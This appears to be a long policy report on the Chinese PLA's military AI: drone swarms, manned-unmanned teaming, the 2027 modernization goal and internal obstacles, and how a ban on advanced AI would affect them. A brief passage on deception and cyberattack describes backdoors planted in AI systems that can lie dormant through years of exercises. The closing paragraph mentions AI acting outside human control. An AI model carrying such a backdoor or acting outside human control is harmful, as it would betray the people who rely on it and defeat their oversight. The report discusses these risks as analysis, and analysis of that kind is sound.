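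The military evidence from 2026 doesn't show whether a model could replace the officer. The claims about the battalion agent come from its developers, and General Zhu's article sets out an aim. InternetUA also mentions that the United States used AI in its air campaign against Iran, but as a planning aid. A proper test would put current models into unfamiliar simulated battles, with missing data and an opponent trying to deceive them, and would measure their worst mistakes as well as their average score. Strong results in mathematics or programming are poor substitutes for such a test, because problems in those fields are usually stated honestly and the answers can be checked. In the ship example, a better model might detect that the "destroyer" is behaving oddly and request another look, but it would still lack any information that the sensors had not collected.

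## Drones, swarms and other unmanned systems

However good its software at headquarters, the PLA still needs sensors near the target. Unmanned systems (aircraft, land vehicles, boats and submarines with no crew aboard) let it put sensors where it would hesitate to send people, and many also carry weapons. *PLA Concepts of UAV Swarms and Manned/Unmanned Teaming*, a study from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, reports that the PLA wants to change from a force of people supported by unmanned systems into one centred on unmanned systems. Wang and colleagues quote researchers at the National University of Defense Technology who expect unmanned systems eventually to equal crewed ones in number.

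### What the PLA has displayed, tested and deployed

Chinese state media supply most of the public evidence on PLA drones, and they tend to blur the difference between displaying a weapon and deploying it. A drone in a parade may be a finished weapon or little more than a shell. A test shows that the system worked at least once, under conditions the testers chose. Deployment means units use the system on real missions.

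The table applies these labels to the main systems. Its sources are Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability*, a state media survey from late 2026; the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025); the trade publication Defense One (2024); and *PLA Watch 14*, a newsletter by Morris, Gao and Cheng of the Asia Society (2026).

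| System | Type | Status | Latest evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WZ-7 | High-altitude reconnaissance drone | Deployed | Patrol over Scarborough Shoal in the South China Sea | Global Times |
| WZ-9 | Large high-altitude drone | "Semi-operational" | Occasional flights from a South China Sea airbase in December 2024 | Department of Defense |
| WZ-10 | Drone that locates enemy radars | Deployed, on the state media account | Supplies intelligence to the army, navy and rocket force | Global Times |
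| GJ-3A | Armed reconnaissance drone | Deployed, on the state media account | First shown in August 2026, alongside the WZ-7 and WZ-10 | Global Times |
| GJ-11 | Stealth strike drone | Tested, perhaps deployed | Hit a target in training | Global Times |
| GJ-21 | Naval version of the GJ-11 | Tested | September 2025 parade; took off from and landed on the assault ship *Sichuan* in October 2026 | Global Times |
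| Truck-launched swarms | Many small drones acting together | Tested | University test shown on television in January 2026 | Morris and colleagues |
| Supply vehicles | Unmanned land vehicles for cargo and casualties | Introduced, scale unknown | Modular payloads, including some for close combat | Defense One |
| Armed ground vehicles | Land vehicles with AI targeting | Tested | Trials for city fighting and perimeter defence | Defense One |

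Reconnaissance drones are the most developed, and they could greatly help long-range strikes on ships that need a recent target position. The rocket-powered WZ-8 reaches an altitude of 20,000 metres and twice the speed of sound, and Morris and colleagues expect it to supply the final targeting data for long-range anti-ship missiles.

Claims about the GJ-11 warrant more caution. Zhang Xuefeng, a commentator on state television, argued that the drone achieved combat capability as soon as its munitions hit the target in training. That is a low standard, because practice targets don't usually jam the drone or fire at it.

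The Pentagon was also sceptical about the AI displayed at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, describing the advertised features as either aspirations or modest abilities for narrow uses. Most of the systems still needed people to program fixed targets beforehand, fly them remotely or provide a lot of other input. The 2026 tests go somewhat further.

There is less evidence about unmanned systems at sea. The September 2025 parade in Beijing included unmanned boats and very large undersea drones, so these count as "displayed". More is known about how the navy trains to defend against unmanned craft. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, traces how the PLA turns lessons from Ukraine into training and equipment. It reviews more than 90 Chinese publications, according to Freedom Bunker's *China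 Is Studying Ukraine's Drone War To Prepare Its Military* (2026). Chinese analysts usually identified an innovation within months, but the PLA took much longer to act on it. The navy added hostile drone boats to an exercise in August 2025 and moved on to live fire in April 2026. In another drill, which state television broadcast on 4 January 2026, a navy unit tried to shoot down several waves of low-flying attack drones approaching from the sea. Morris and colleagues consider it most noteworthy that the PLA's annual training requirements now include drone warfare, which is no longer confined to one-off exercises.

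### Remote control, supervision and full autonomy

Under remote control, a person steers the drone over a radio or cable link, watches its camera feed and decides when to strike. If the link fails, the drone is usually lost. Under supervised autonomy, software flies the drone and often searches for targets, while a person "on the loop" can still call off an attack. A fully autonomous drone selects and attacks targets within limits that people set before launch, and no one needs to approve the strike or be in contact with the drone.

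Real systems mix these arrangements. A drone may fly itself to an area before a person takes control for the attack. A drone that flies to preset coordinates needs no link to an operator, but its software makes no more decisions than an old cruise missile's. A manufacturer's claim that its drones operate "without human control" therefore means little unless we know which decisions the software makes.

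The speed of drone warfare pushes the PLA towards letting software make more of these decisions. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in the PLA Daily argue that drone war moves too fast for China's chain of command, though American analysts doubt that the party will let even its officers decide for themselves.

### How a swarm works

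A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so a person can command the group instead of steering each drone. Drones in a light show are not a swarm, because each one follows a preprogrammed path.

Suppose a swarm has to find and attack air defence launchers hidden in a valley. Each drone normally finds its position by satellite navigation. If jamming blocks the signal, it can estimate its position from its own motion or by matching its camera image to a stored map. Meanwhile, a small recognition model searches the camera image for launchers.

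The drones then share their positions, speeds, remaining battery and detections. Connecting every pair of drones in a swarm of 200 would require 19,900 links, but about 600 are enough if each drone communicates only with its six nearest neighbours. Information then passes across the swarm from neighbour to neighbour with a short delay. The Chinese journals that Wang and colleagues reviewed include work on "event-triggered" formation control, which cuts the traffic further by having a drone transmit an update only when it has strayed noticeably from the position its neighbours predict. Fewer transmissions also give the enemy less to detect.

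Keeping formation takes little intelligence. Each drone tries to hold a set distance from its neighbours. Suppose a drone should be 50 metres behind the one in front and 50 metres ahead of the one behind, but the actual gaps are 60 and 45 metres. It would have to move forward 10 metres to correct the first gap and 5 metres to correct the second, so the software averages the two and aims for a point 7.5 metres ahead. Every drone repeats this many times a second, with an extra rule to swerve if another gets dangerously close. This holds the formation together without any drone tracking the whole of it.

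Allocating tasks is harder. Headquarters faces the same matching problem with its missiles and aircraft, but the drones may have to solve it without a central computer. A common method is an auction, in which each drone calculates a bid for each target from its distance, battery and payload, then passes on the best bids it has received. When the bids stop changing, each target is assigned to the drone with the best bid. The remaining drones can search, act as decoys or wait to replace those assigned.

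The auction can go wrong if jamming splits the swarm into two groups that cannot communicate. Each group then runs its own auction, and both may send a drone to the same launcher while the other launcher is left alone. Designers prepare for this with default rules, such as treating a silent neighbour as lost, finishing the current task, or searching a particular sector and then returning. These rules work as long as the battle roughly matches what the designers expected.

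### The 200-drone test

On 20 January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV reported that, in a test by researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, a single soldier could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched at the same time from several vehicles. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post account, adds that the researchers trained the swarm in simulators and in real flights. The drones could switch between reconnaissance, distraction and attack. Xiang Xiaojia, one of the researchers, said that each drone carried its own algorithm and that the swarm worked through "autonomous negotiation". The team had also tested software that lets drones plan their own routes and keep searching during electromagnetic interference.

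"Control" here almost certainly means supervision. According to DroneXL (2026), the operator of such a swarm typically acts as a mission commander, not a pilot. A person who divided an hour equally among 200 drones would have 18 seconds for each, enough to notice a problem but not to identify each target carefully.

A second demonstration followed on 25 March, when CCTV showed a system called Atlas, made up of a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle, going through a whole operation. The testers put three similar-looking targets in the strike zone, according to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*. The state arms maker China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) says that one person can control a swarm of 96 drones. According to Hosford's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), CETC's engineers also claim that the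 drones can finish the mission together "even with zero signal".

These tests make it likely that the PLA can launch large numbers of drones together and have them divide up simple tasks. They don't show how many would reach their targets in a war. The public accounts of the January test leave out the loss rate, how strong the jamming was, how far away the jammer was, and whether it blocked satellite navigation as well as the links between drones. A real opponent would change frequencies, attack the launch trucks, put out decoys and shoot at the drones.

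The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how large the difference could be. Russian jamming at first neutralized 90 per cent of Ukrainian drones, according to DroneXL, and at that rate a swarm of 200 would shrink to 20. Those drones depended on radio control, so a swarm with good onboard software should do considerably better. The war produced other ways to counter jamming, including drones that trail 10 to 20 kilometres of optical fibre and drones that navigate by camera.

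Global Times' *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* summarises an article by CETC's research institute, which warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. The institute considers the technology mature for swarms of identical drones. It still sees problems with using mixed swarms under heavy jamming, finding small targets against a cluttered background, adapting tactics to an opponent and learning during an operation. It also complains of duplicated projects and hype in the industry. CETC sells swarms and has no obvious reason to invent these weaknesses, so this is some of the better evidence available of the technology's limits.

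### The GJ-11 and the crewed J-20

Manned-unmanned teaming pairs drones with crewed aircraft. A drone can fly ahead with its sensors on or draw enemy fire, while the crewed aircraft stays back and keeps its own radar off. Wang and colleagues cite Chinese footage from 2025 of the GJ-11 drone working with the J-20 stealth fighter. At Zhuhai in 2024, China showed a model of a two-seat J-20 that would control such drones, presumably so the second crew member could direct them while the pilot flies.

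The footage is evidence of little more than cooperation in flight. In an interview with Global Times, the Chinese military commentator Song Zhongping distinguished between drones that a crewed aircraft sends to scout or strike and true unmanned wingmen that could accompany fighters in air combat. He said the wingmen would need highly advanced AI and are still under development.

The China Aerospace Studies Institute concluded in 2025 that the PLA had fully realized neither swarms nor teaming. It judged that the swarm concepts were probably more mature and more likely to appear in a near-term conflict (The Washington Times, 2025). Swarms still seem to be ahead after the 2026 tests, though the naval landing in October suggests that the larger drones are catching up.

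### Small models and cheap hardware

None of this depends much on frontier models. A small Chinese company, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, advertises a vision module with "autonomous target recognition" that fits on a quadrotor with 10-inch propellers. Hosford thinks the company is seeking PLA contracts, so its claims may be inflated, but the idea is technically ordinary. Widely used models for detecting objects in images have only a few million parameters and run on cheap chips.

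A frontier model would be a poor fit for such an aircraft. A single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip can draw 700 watts, roughly what a small quadrotor needs to stay in the air, and the largest models need several. Keeping the model on the ground would save the weight but require a link for every decision, and jamming is often worst near the target. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers its last 300 metres in ten seconds. If a small model can keep a vehicle centred in the camera image for those ten seconds, the drone can still hit it after the operator loses the video feed.

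Russia's experience supports the same conclusion. Its forces take existing AI tools, test them in combat and scale up what works, according to Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), which introduces a CSIS report by Bondar. More capable models could help indirectly by, for example, writing control software or generating training images for the small models. But engineers can do that work without them, though more slowly, and a limit on training larger models would not make the existing detectors worse.

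Software cannot make up for drones that were never built, however, and China starts from a very strong position in production. Market estimates commonly give DJI, a Shenzhen company, about 70 per cent or more of the world's civilian drone sales. Hosford adds that China is far ahead of other countries in making batteries, which largely determine how far a small drone can fly and how much it can carry. The title of Russia Matters' *Chinese Drone Tech Fuels Both Sides of Russia-Ukraine War* (2025) indicates that both armies in Ukraine have used Chinese drone technology.

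China does not publish its output of military drones, and the available figures do not measure it. CNA's *China Readies Drone Swarms for Future War* (2025) cites a 2023 industry report on one manufacturer, which estimated a 67 per cent rise in Chinese military spending on drones after the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 came out. That estimate cannot be converted into a number of aircraft.

Civilian drones might add to the total. In a 2025 study, Colonel Zhao Hui and Major Zhang Yicheng of the PLA discuss mobilizing commercial drones on a large scale in wartime. Gertz puts the number at millions in *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare(Ⅰ)*. Zhao and Zhang would embed manufacturers' technicians in combat units, and they write that civilian drones and self-driving vehicles could go to the battlefield "with only minor modifications" (quoted by Gertz in *China shifting military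 forces to advanced drone warfare(Ⅱ)*). Minor modifications are plausibly enough for scouting and carrying supplies, but much less likely to be enough for attacking a defended target, since an ordinary civilian drone depends on radio and satellite signals that a military jammer can block.

### Does AI favour quantity?

Burdette and others at RAND suggested in 2026 that AI might give quantity an advantage over quality. In Wang and colleagues' summary of the hypothesis, many cheap systems may become more cost-effective than a few expensive ones. This would suit China, which leads in cheap drones.

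AI might have this effect partly because it changes how drones are controlled. A hundred remotely piloted drones need about a hundred pilots and a hundred usable radio channels. If the drones can coordinate themselves, the number a military can use at once depends instead on how many its factories can build and its trucks can launch.

Defences also fail abruptly when they run out of shots. Suppose a ship has 40 interceptor missiles, each with a 90 per cent chance of destroying one drone. If 40 drones attack, about four get through. If 100 attack, the ship destroys about 36 and the other 64 get through, so an attacker who sends two and a half times as many drones gets 16 times as many past the defences.

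A 1916 model of combat by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester gives the idea some theoretical support. In the model, if every unit on each side can fire at any unit on the other, a side's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to the quality of each unit. To match 300 cheap drones, 100 better ones would each have to be nine times as effective. But the condition that every unit can fire at any enemy unit is hard to meet. Drones that arrive one at a time, or attack the same target by mistake, lose the squared advantage, so much depends on whether the swarm's coordination survives jamming.

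The war in Ukraine offers partial evidence that large numbers of drones can strain a defence even when the drones are simple. Russia sharply increased its launches of Shahed attack drones from September 2024, and CSIS (2025) warned that mass production of harder-to-intercept versions could tip the war in Moscow's favour unless Ukraine got more help with air defence. Most Shaheds of that period flew to preset coordinates with little AI, so AI would add to an advantage that already exists.

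Defenders can also lower the cost of stopping drones by using guns, lasers and microwave weapons, which cost far less per shot than missiles. A microwave beam can disable several drones at once, so it is well suited to dense swarms. China displayed a truck-mounted microwave weapon, the Hurricane 3000, at its September 2025 parade. Norinco claims a range of 3 kilometres for it, and Morris and colleagues describe it as part of a network with lasers and artillery. Other countries can build similar weapons, but a 3-kilometre range protects only the immediate surroundings, so a defender would need a great many of them.

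Distance is probably the bigger problem for China. An earlier CNA paper found that the PLA is developing autonomous swarms for an invasion or blockade of Taiwan, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Small quadrotors cannot cross it, and even the 100-kilometre data link that Hosford singles out as unusual for a civilian product would fall short. A drone that can cross with a useful warhead is larger and more expensive. China could instead carry small drones most of the way on ships or aircraft, but the defender could attack those carriers before they launch the drones. The case for using large numbers of drones is therefore stronger near China's own coast, or after troops have landed, than during the crossing.

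The PLA may also be buying the wrong mix of drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) argues that long-standing investment in AI-enabled swarms and in large, sophisticated reconnaissance drones is probably skewing the lessons the PLA draws from Ukraine and the Middle East. If so, China could have the world's best cheap-drone industry and still give its forces too few simple drones.

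### Where narrow AI runs out

Today's narrow AI can keep a drone stable, navigate by camera, recognise common types of vehicle and ship, hold formation, divide up a list of known targets and guide the final dive. Engineers can train software on each task through millions of simulated runs. Narrow AI may even be able to dogfight, since American researchers have trained narrow systems to manoeuvre against human pilots.

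Some of the remaining gaps are also ordinary engineering problems. A mixed swarm of aircraft, vehicles and boats needs common data formats and compatible radios, so CETC calls for unified standards, which more powerful AI would not supply.

Better general reasoning would matter when the task changes. A swarm may meet a kind of decoy it was not trained to recognise, or find that the launchers have gone and a bridge is now the more important target. An unmanned wingman would have to infer the lead pilot's intent from a few hurried words, and decide what to do if the pilot is shot down. Recognition software can correctly identify a missile launcher without detecting whether its crew is preparing to fire or surrendering. Wang and colleagues regard swarm operations as under active development but not yet mature. The ability to handle these open-ended situations is likely to mature last.

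## The 2027 goal and the obstacles inside the PLA

The party wants the PLA to reach a set of modernization goals by 2027, the centenary of the 1 August 1927 uprising to which the PLA dates its founding. In 2017 Xi had already told the PLA to "basically complete" its modernization by 2035 and to become a "world-class" force by the middle of the century, in practice 2049, when the People's Republic turns 100. According to the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025), the Central Military Commission adopted the 2027 goal internally in late 2019 as a nearer milestone. The party announced it in October 2020, at the plenum that also made the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization official policy.

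The goal's public wording is vague. The PLA is supposed to speed up that integrated development and modernize its theory, organization, personnel and weapons faster. Outsiders could hardly tell whether the PLA had met such a goal, so they look for more specific requirements behind it.

### What the goal requires

The Pentagon's report came out in December 2025, deals mostly with 2024 and appears to be the latest edition. In it, the Pentagon notes that the PLA ties the 2027 goal to three "strategic capabilities", which it interprets as follows:

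- "Strategic decisive victory" (战略决胜) means being able to win a war at an acceptable cost. The PLA probably measures itself against a war over Taiwan in which the United States intervenes, the hardest case it plans for.
- "Strategic counterbalance" (战略制衡) means having strong enough nuclear and other strategic forces to keep the United States out of such a war, or at least to limit its part in it.
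- "Strategic deterrence and control" (战略慑控) means being able to stop other countries from joining in or taking advantage.

Much of this is inference. The Pentagon qualifies each reading with "likely" or "probably" and acknowledges that China has not revealed significant requirements of the goal. These cautious readings are a better guide than the unqualified claim in the Pentagon's executive summary that China thinks it will be capable of winning a Taiwan war before 2028.

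Even on the stronger reading, being able to fight a war would not mean that China had decided to start one. A deadline helps an armed force coordinate its purchases, training and reorganization. The decision to attack would depend on politics in Taiwan, what China's leaders expected the United States to do, and the damage to China's economy. A force that could credibly win would also be useful without a war. The Pentagon notes that Chinese media have connected the 2027 goal with bringing Taiwan's leaders to the negotiating table on Beijing's terms. It also notes that the PLA has instructions to achieve political objectives without war where possible.

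American warnings about the coming years rest only partly on the 2027 goal. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) calls the next 24 months a crucial window for Taiwan. In UDN's *九合一選舉前美國報告示警 兩岸關係進入關鍵24個月* (2026), the commission's chair, Randall Schriver, attributes the choice of 24 months to Xi's instruction that the PLA be ready in 2027, but also to Taiwan's local elections in November 2026 and its presidential election in 2028. The commission thinks that in 2028 the PLA may still be getting stronger while Beijing loses confidence in political and economic pressure. If so, China would have little military reason to hurry in 2027, and a blockade could become more tempting later for political reasons.

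### What a Taiwan campaign needs from AI

The Pentagon lists an amphibious invasion, a bombardment and possibly a blockade as China's options for taking Taiwan by force. An invasion requires the widest range of tasks, which the table ranks by how much they depend on AI. The ranking is a judgement based on how each task works, and other analysts might order the middle rows differently.

| Requirement | What it mostly takes | What AI could add | Dependence on AI |
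|---|---|---|---|
| Sealift | Ships, ports, crews, good weather | Loading plans and schedules | Low |
| Logistics | Stocks, trucks, cranes, repair crews | Forecasts of fuel, ammunition and spare parts | Low to moderate |
| Missile strikes | Missiles, launchers, target positions | Detection and tracking of moving targets | Low against airfields, high against ships |
| Air and sea control | Aircraft, ships, submarines, trained crews | Sensor processing, jamming, unmanned craft | Moderate |
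| Command | Experienced staffs, working networks, joint practice | Data fusion, planning, faster decisions | High |

Software may add little to sealift. Suppose the PLA's ships could land 20,000 troops in one crossing, and software that made loading 10 per cent more efficient raised that to 22,000. If the defenders then sank a quarter of the ships, the next crossing would land 16,500, which is 5,500 fewer, while the software had added only 2,000. More landing ships or better escorts would help more than a better AI model.

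The Pentagon estimates that PLA missiles could effectively hit targets up to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the Chinese mainland, though the effect on American forces would depend on the PLA launching enough strikes. AI matters here mainly for tracking ships, and the PLA already has much of the equipment for that. China had more than 500 satellites capable of reconnaissance by the end of 2024, and the Pentagon reports that the PLA is fielding automated detection and tracking from low orbit, which is a task for narrow AI.

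Ammunition may also matter more than AI for the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) argues that the United States has depleted its weapons stocks so far that they can no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. If that is right, the shortage would improve China's chances in a war over Taiwan even if its AI did not change.

Command depends most on AI, partly because the PLA has designed it that way. Since 2021, PLA writers have described "multi-domain precision warfare" as the core operational concept. It calls for a central command to use a network of sensors and communications to find weak points in the American system, then combine forces from every domain to attack them. The Pentagon considers processing this information with AI and big data a primary aspect of the concept. A headquarters without good AI could still run a campaign, but it would have trouble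 running this kind of campaign at the intended speed.

### A ban that began in 2027

A ban on advanced AI would stop the development of general-purpose AI more capable than the best models that existed when the ban began. If it began in 2027, it would hardly affect what the PLA could do that year. The ships, missiles and satellites for a campaign in 2027 are mostly in service or under construction, and the PLA would not have time to test and buy a model released that year and train staff to use it.

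The PLA also changes its methods slowly. It issued its current joint doctrine in November 2020, 21 years after the previous generation, and in 2025 was still working through dozens of subordinate texts. PLA leaders complain that they cannot update doctrine as lessons come in. Another gap of the same length would put the next generation in 2041. Individual units can adopt software much faster, but the PLA could plausibly spend much of the time until 2035 learning to use the AI of 2027.

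By 2035, a ban still in force would have begun to hold China's military back more. The Pentagon expects China's sixth-generation combat aircraft, which first flew in December 2024, to be operational by then and able to guide uncrewed aircraft. It also reports that the navy aims to have nine aircraft carriers. China could still build the aircraft and ships, but the ban would probably limit how much the uncrewed aircraft could do on their own. It would probably also delay automating decisions that Wang and colleagues think current AI cannot handle.

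The loss by 2049 could be much larger, but nobody can estimate it with confidence because it depends on how AI would have developed over another 22 years. "World-class" is also a relative standard. Wang and colleagues take it to mean matching or exceeding the American armed forces, and China could do that without advanced AI if the United States had none either. Some PLA writers want more than parity. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wrote in 2025 that intelligentization should create a "new generational gap" with the forces of developed countries. A long ban would hurt that ambition more than it would hurt the official goal.

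### Scarce data and weak algorithms

How much a ban would hurt the PLA also depends on what is already holding it back. A ban would prolong only the obstacles that better AI would remove. PLA authors openly discuss several that have other causes.

Wang and colleagues report that PLA researchers find real-world data scarce and poorly integrated. They have too little data on complex air combat and on the underwater environment, where sensors are also limited. A model that recognises submarines by their sound, for example, needs recordings of many boats at different speeds and depths. The PLA can record its own submarines, but American submarines are harder to record because their crews try to stay quiet.

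The researchers propose collecting more data in varied conditions, standardizing measurements across systems, and filling the gaps with synthetic data from simulators. Synthetic data are cheap to produce, but they reflect the assumptions of the simulator's designers. If the designers believe an American submarine is louder than it is, a detector trained on the data will learn the wrong acoustic signature. Wang and colleagues think the best data would come from using AI systems in exercises or in combat. The PLA is developing professional "blue forces", units that imitate American equipment, organization and tactics, which could make exercise data more useful. How accurately these units can imitate American forces is limited by China's intelligence about them.

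More capable AI could learn more from each recording and build better simulators. But it could not supply facts about American forces that China has never observed, so it would ease the data shortage without ending it.

The shortage also weakens the algorithms. A model with millions of parameters trained on only 50 recordings can memorise all of them, including the background noise, and then fail on a new one. PLA researchers therefore work on models with fewer parameters, fine-tuning with small samples, and correcting for interference in underwater and aerial data. Some combine machine learning with game theory, the mathematics of how opponents respond to each other's choices, so that a system trained on few battles still accounts for the enemy's reactions.

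Better AI would remove this obstacle almost by definition, but much of the improvement could come from narrow AI. The small, specialised models that these researchers want are far less advanced than frontier models, and China's shortage of advanced chips should slow work on them less than work on large models. A ban on the most capable general-purpose systems would mostly deprive the researchers of a tool that might have helped them design these small models.

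### Officers who have to use it

The PLA uses the term "five incapables" for commanders who struggle to judge a situation, understand what higher authorities intend, make operational decisions, deploy forces and deal with the unexpected. Wang and colleagues note that AI now also requires officers to work with recommendations they did not produce. A PLA Daily commentary compared new equipment to a violin, because how well it performs depends on the skill of the person using it.

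The two problems are connected because an officer who cannot judge a situation independently has little basis for rejecting a bad recommendation from an AI model. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that users must ask the right questions, know the model's limits and decide who is accountable, because a model cannot take responsibility for its recommendations.

PLA authors have suggested a standard curriculum of AI courses, a library of worked cases and better career incentives. One proposal is to send personnel temporarily to major national construction projects that use AI, so they gain practical experience. The PLA has also turned a college into the Information Support Force Engineering University, which opened in June 2025 with ten majors, including big data and intelligent vision. These measures take years to have an effect, because graduates start in junior posts while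 their seniors make the decisions.

Another approach is to make the software easier to use. Chinese researchers are studying how a system should adapt its advice to the user, the stage of the decision and the uncertainty of the information. A more capable model would probably do this much better, since it could answer follow-up questions and explain options in ordinary language. Wang and colleagues expect that the PLA may use advanced AI to make up for weaknesses in its commanders and staffs, and single this out as something to watch. A ban would therefore deprive the PLA of some of this help.

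But a more reliable system may also lead officers to stop checking its recommendations. Suppose an officer reviews 20 a day. If one in ten is wrong, the officer sees two errors a day on average and learns to look for them. If one in a thousand is wrong, the officer sees one about every 50 days and may well have stopped checking. The more reliable system is clearly safer in conditions like those of its tests, but in a war, when an enemy is trying to cause errors, officers who had stopped checking would be a serious weakness.

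### Deception and cyberattack

PLA writers expect an enemy to try to compromise the PLA's AI systems. They assume that the United States will also adopt military AI, and Chinese researchers study how to counter enemy radar, drones and cyberattacks when both sides use it. Besides the fake signals and poisoned data discussed earlier, they worry about backdoors, hidden ways into a system planted before the PLA began to use it. A backdoor could go unused through years of exercises, so good results in peacetime would be little reassurance. Scholars at the PLA Army Research Institute have developed a framework for rating how vulnerable the PLA's AI systems are, and others work on detecting malicious code.

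Kang and Li of the Army Engineering University worry that if many headquarters relied on the same computing centre, an enemy could cripple all of them by striking the centre or the power plant that supplies it. The PLA could guard against this with backup centres and smaller models that run locally, though this would cost money and somewhat reduce performance.

More capable AI would help defenders find flaws in their software and notice signals that don't fit together, but it would also help attackers find the same flaws and make more convincing fakes. It is unclear which side would gain more, and the answer may differ between cyberattack and deception. The dependence on power and computing centres would remain and probably grow, because the largest models need the most hardware. In this area, a ban might even spare the PLA some trouble, provided its opponents observed it too.

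### Joint training

A Taiwan campaign would require the army, navy, air force and rocket force to fight under one command. The 2020 doctrine was the first to set out how the theatre commands, the regional headquarters that would run a war, should organize joint operations and who has authority over what. PLA leaders and academics had called the long delay in issuing it a key obstacle to building a unified force.

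Written rules help only once people have practised them. In a landing, for example, pilots have to know when the ships will fire, and the ships' crews have to know which aircraft are friendly. Units that have trained separately tend to use different procedures, and a plan that looks sound at headquarters can fail because of a misunderstood message.

The PLA has made progress. Its National Defense University rebuilt its course for joint commanders in 2021, and in at least one version each student has to act as a theatre commander in three scenarios. In 2024 the Eastern Theater Command led two large exercises around Taiwan, in which the coast guard took part alongside the services. The Pentagon saw signs of better command and control than the year before, but no enemy was trying to disrupt the exercises. PLA writers use the phrase "peace disease" for the habits of a force that has not fought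 for decades. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) adopts the phrase and examines whether the PLA is ready for battle.

AI can greatly improve practice at headquarters. According to the Pentagon, the PLA wants its wargames to show commanders the likely results of different courses of action, and is almost certainly adding AI to them. A more capable model could play the American commander more inventively than a scripted opponent does. But crews would still need to practise at sea and in the air with the other services, so more capable AI would improve the planning of a joint operation much more than its execution.

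### The purges

Xi has removed so many senior officers that few remain at the top of the PLA. The Central Military Commission had seven members in 2022, and only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who is known for leading corruption investigations in the armed forces, remain. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reports that the party promoted Zhang to the Politburo at a plenum in October 2026, when the Politburo had no military members left. The plenum also confirmed 33 expulsions from the party. One analyst put attendance at 74 per cent, the lowest since Mao's time.

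The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) cites a CSIS count of more than 100 senior officers removed between 2022 and February 2026. They include Lin Xiangyang, who led the Eastern Theater Command and so would have run a campaign against Taiwan. Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the joint staff, came under investigation in January 2026. On 21 September, China announced that it had removed two top generals over alleged disloyalty and corruption (Ruberry, 2026, *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'*).

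The purges can weaken the PLA in several ways. The PLA has lost experience, since Zhang Youxia had fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam and hardly anyone else at his level had. New commanders need time to learn their posts and to work together. The survivors may avoid giving bad news or taking risks. The purges also cast doubt on officers who got their posts through the men now in disgrace. Admiral Miao Hua, whom the party expelled in 2025, had spent seven years recommending people for senior promotions, possibly in exchange for bribes.

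Corruption had already damaged equipment. The Pentagon links it to malfunctioning lids on missile silos, and possibly to the sinking of a new submarine at the pier. In March 2024 He Weidong, then a vice chairman of the commission, criticized poor equipment and the false reports sent to the leadership. The party expelled him too, in October 2025. False reports are a particular problem for AI, because planning software that relies on an inflated readiness report will assign a brigade tasks it cannot carry out.

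Even so, modernization has continued. The review commission's 2026 report found that PLA forces had made steady progress towards readiness for an invasion in 2027, according to Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*. The Pentagon had reached a similar view a year earlier, and thought the campaign could make the PLA more proficient in the long run if it removed the causes of corruption. In 2024, while the investigations were under way, China launched 67 reconnaissance-capable satellites and its third aircraft carrier began sea trials. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) reports a Washington consultancy's estimate that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States. Such comparisons depend heavily on how the analyst converts prices, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

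The evidence for steady progress is strongest for hardware, and shipyards can keep working while seats on the Central Military Commission are empty. The purges mainly affect command, which is harder to observe from outside. In Infobae's *Xi Jinping amplía la purga de generales de alto rango en China* (2026), Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, says the purges will probably limit the PLA's preparations for a major conflict in the short term. That seems the most reasonable view for 2027. According to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*, the party congress that should settle the next military leadership will meet in the second half of that year, so new commanders may have only a few months before the deadline. The vacancies should be filled well before 2035, though further purges are possible.

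The purges have political causes, which a ban on advanced AI would not change. Better AI would not make officers honest or restore trust between Xi and his generals, though it might help inexperienced replacements with staff work and could detect some kinds of fraud in procurement records.

### Party control and trust in machines

The purges have also concentrated power. The review commission concludes that Xi now holds more military authority than any Chinese leader since Mao. He trusts so few generals that he may not want to give machines authority to act without him. The party already places political commissars beside PLA commanders to keep the commanders loyal, and it can dismiss or imprison those who disobey, but it can't control software by threatening punishment.

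Distrust of officers could also push Xi the other way. Software has no ties to patrons or factions and can't be bribed, and a headquarters can install the same rules in every unit. If Xi fears disloyal generals more than faulty programs, he might prefer machines that follow instructions from the centre to people who use their own judgement. That would favour centralized command over the dispersed decision centres that some PLA theorists imagine.

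Wang and colleagues found no PLA journal articles or reports specifically about "politically reliable" AI, although civilian authorities have issued rules that penalise AI output for defaming the PLA. The PLA may assume that any system it uses will be politically reliable. Wang and colleagues also found little about AI acting outside human control or escalating a conflict. The PLA may discuss these subjects in classified journals, so the gap is only weak evidence that it is complacent about them.

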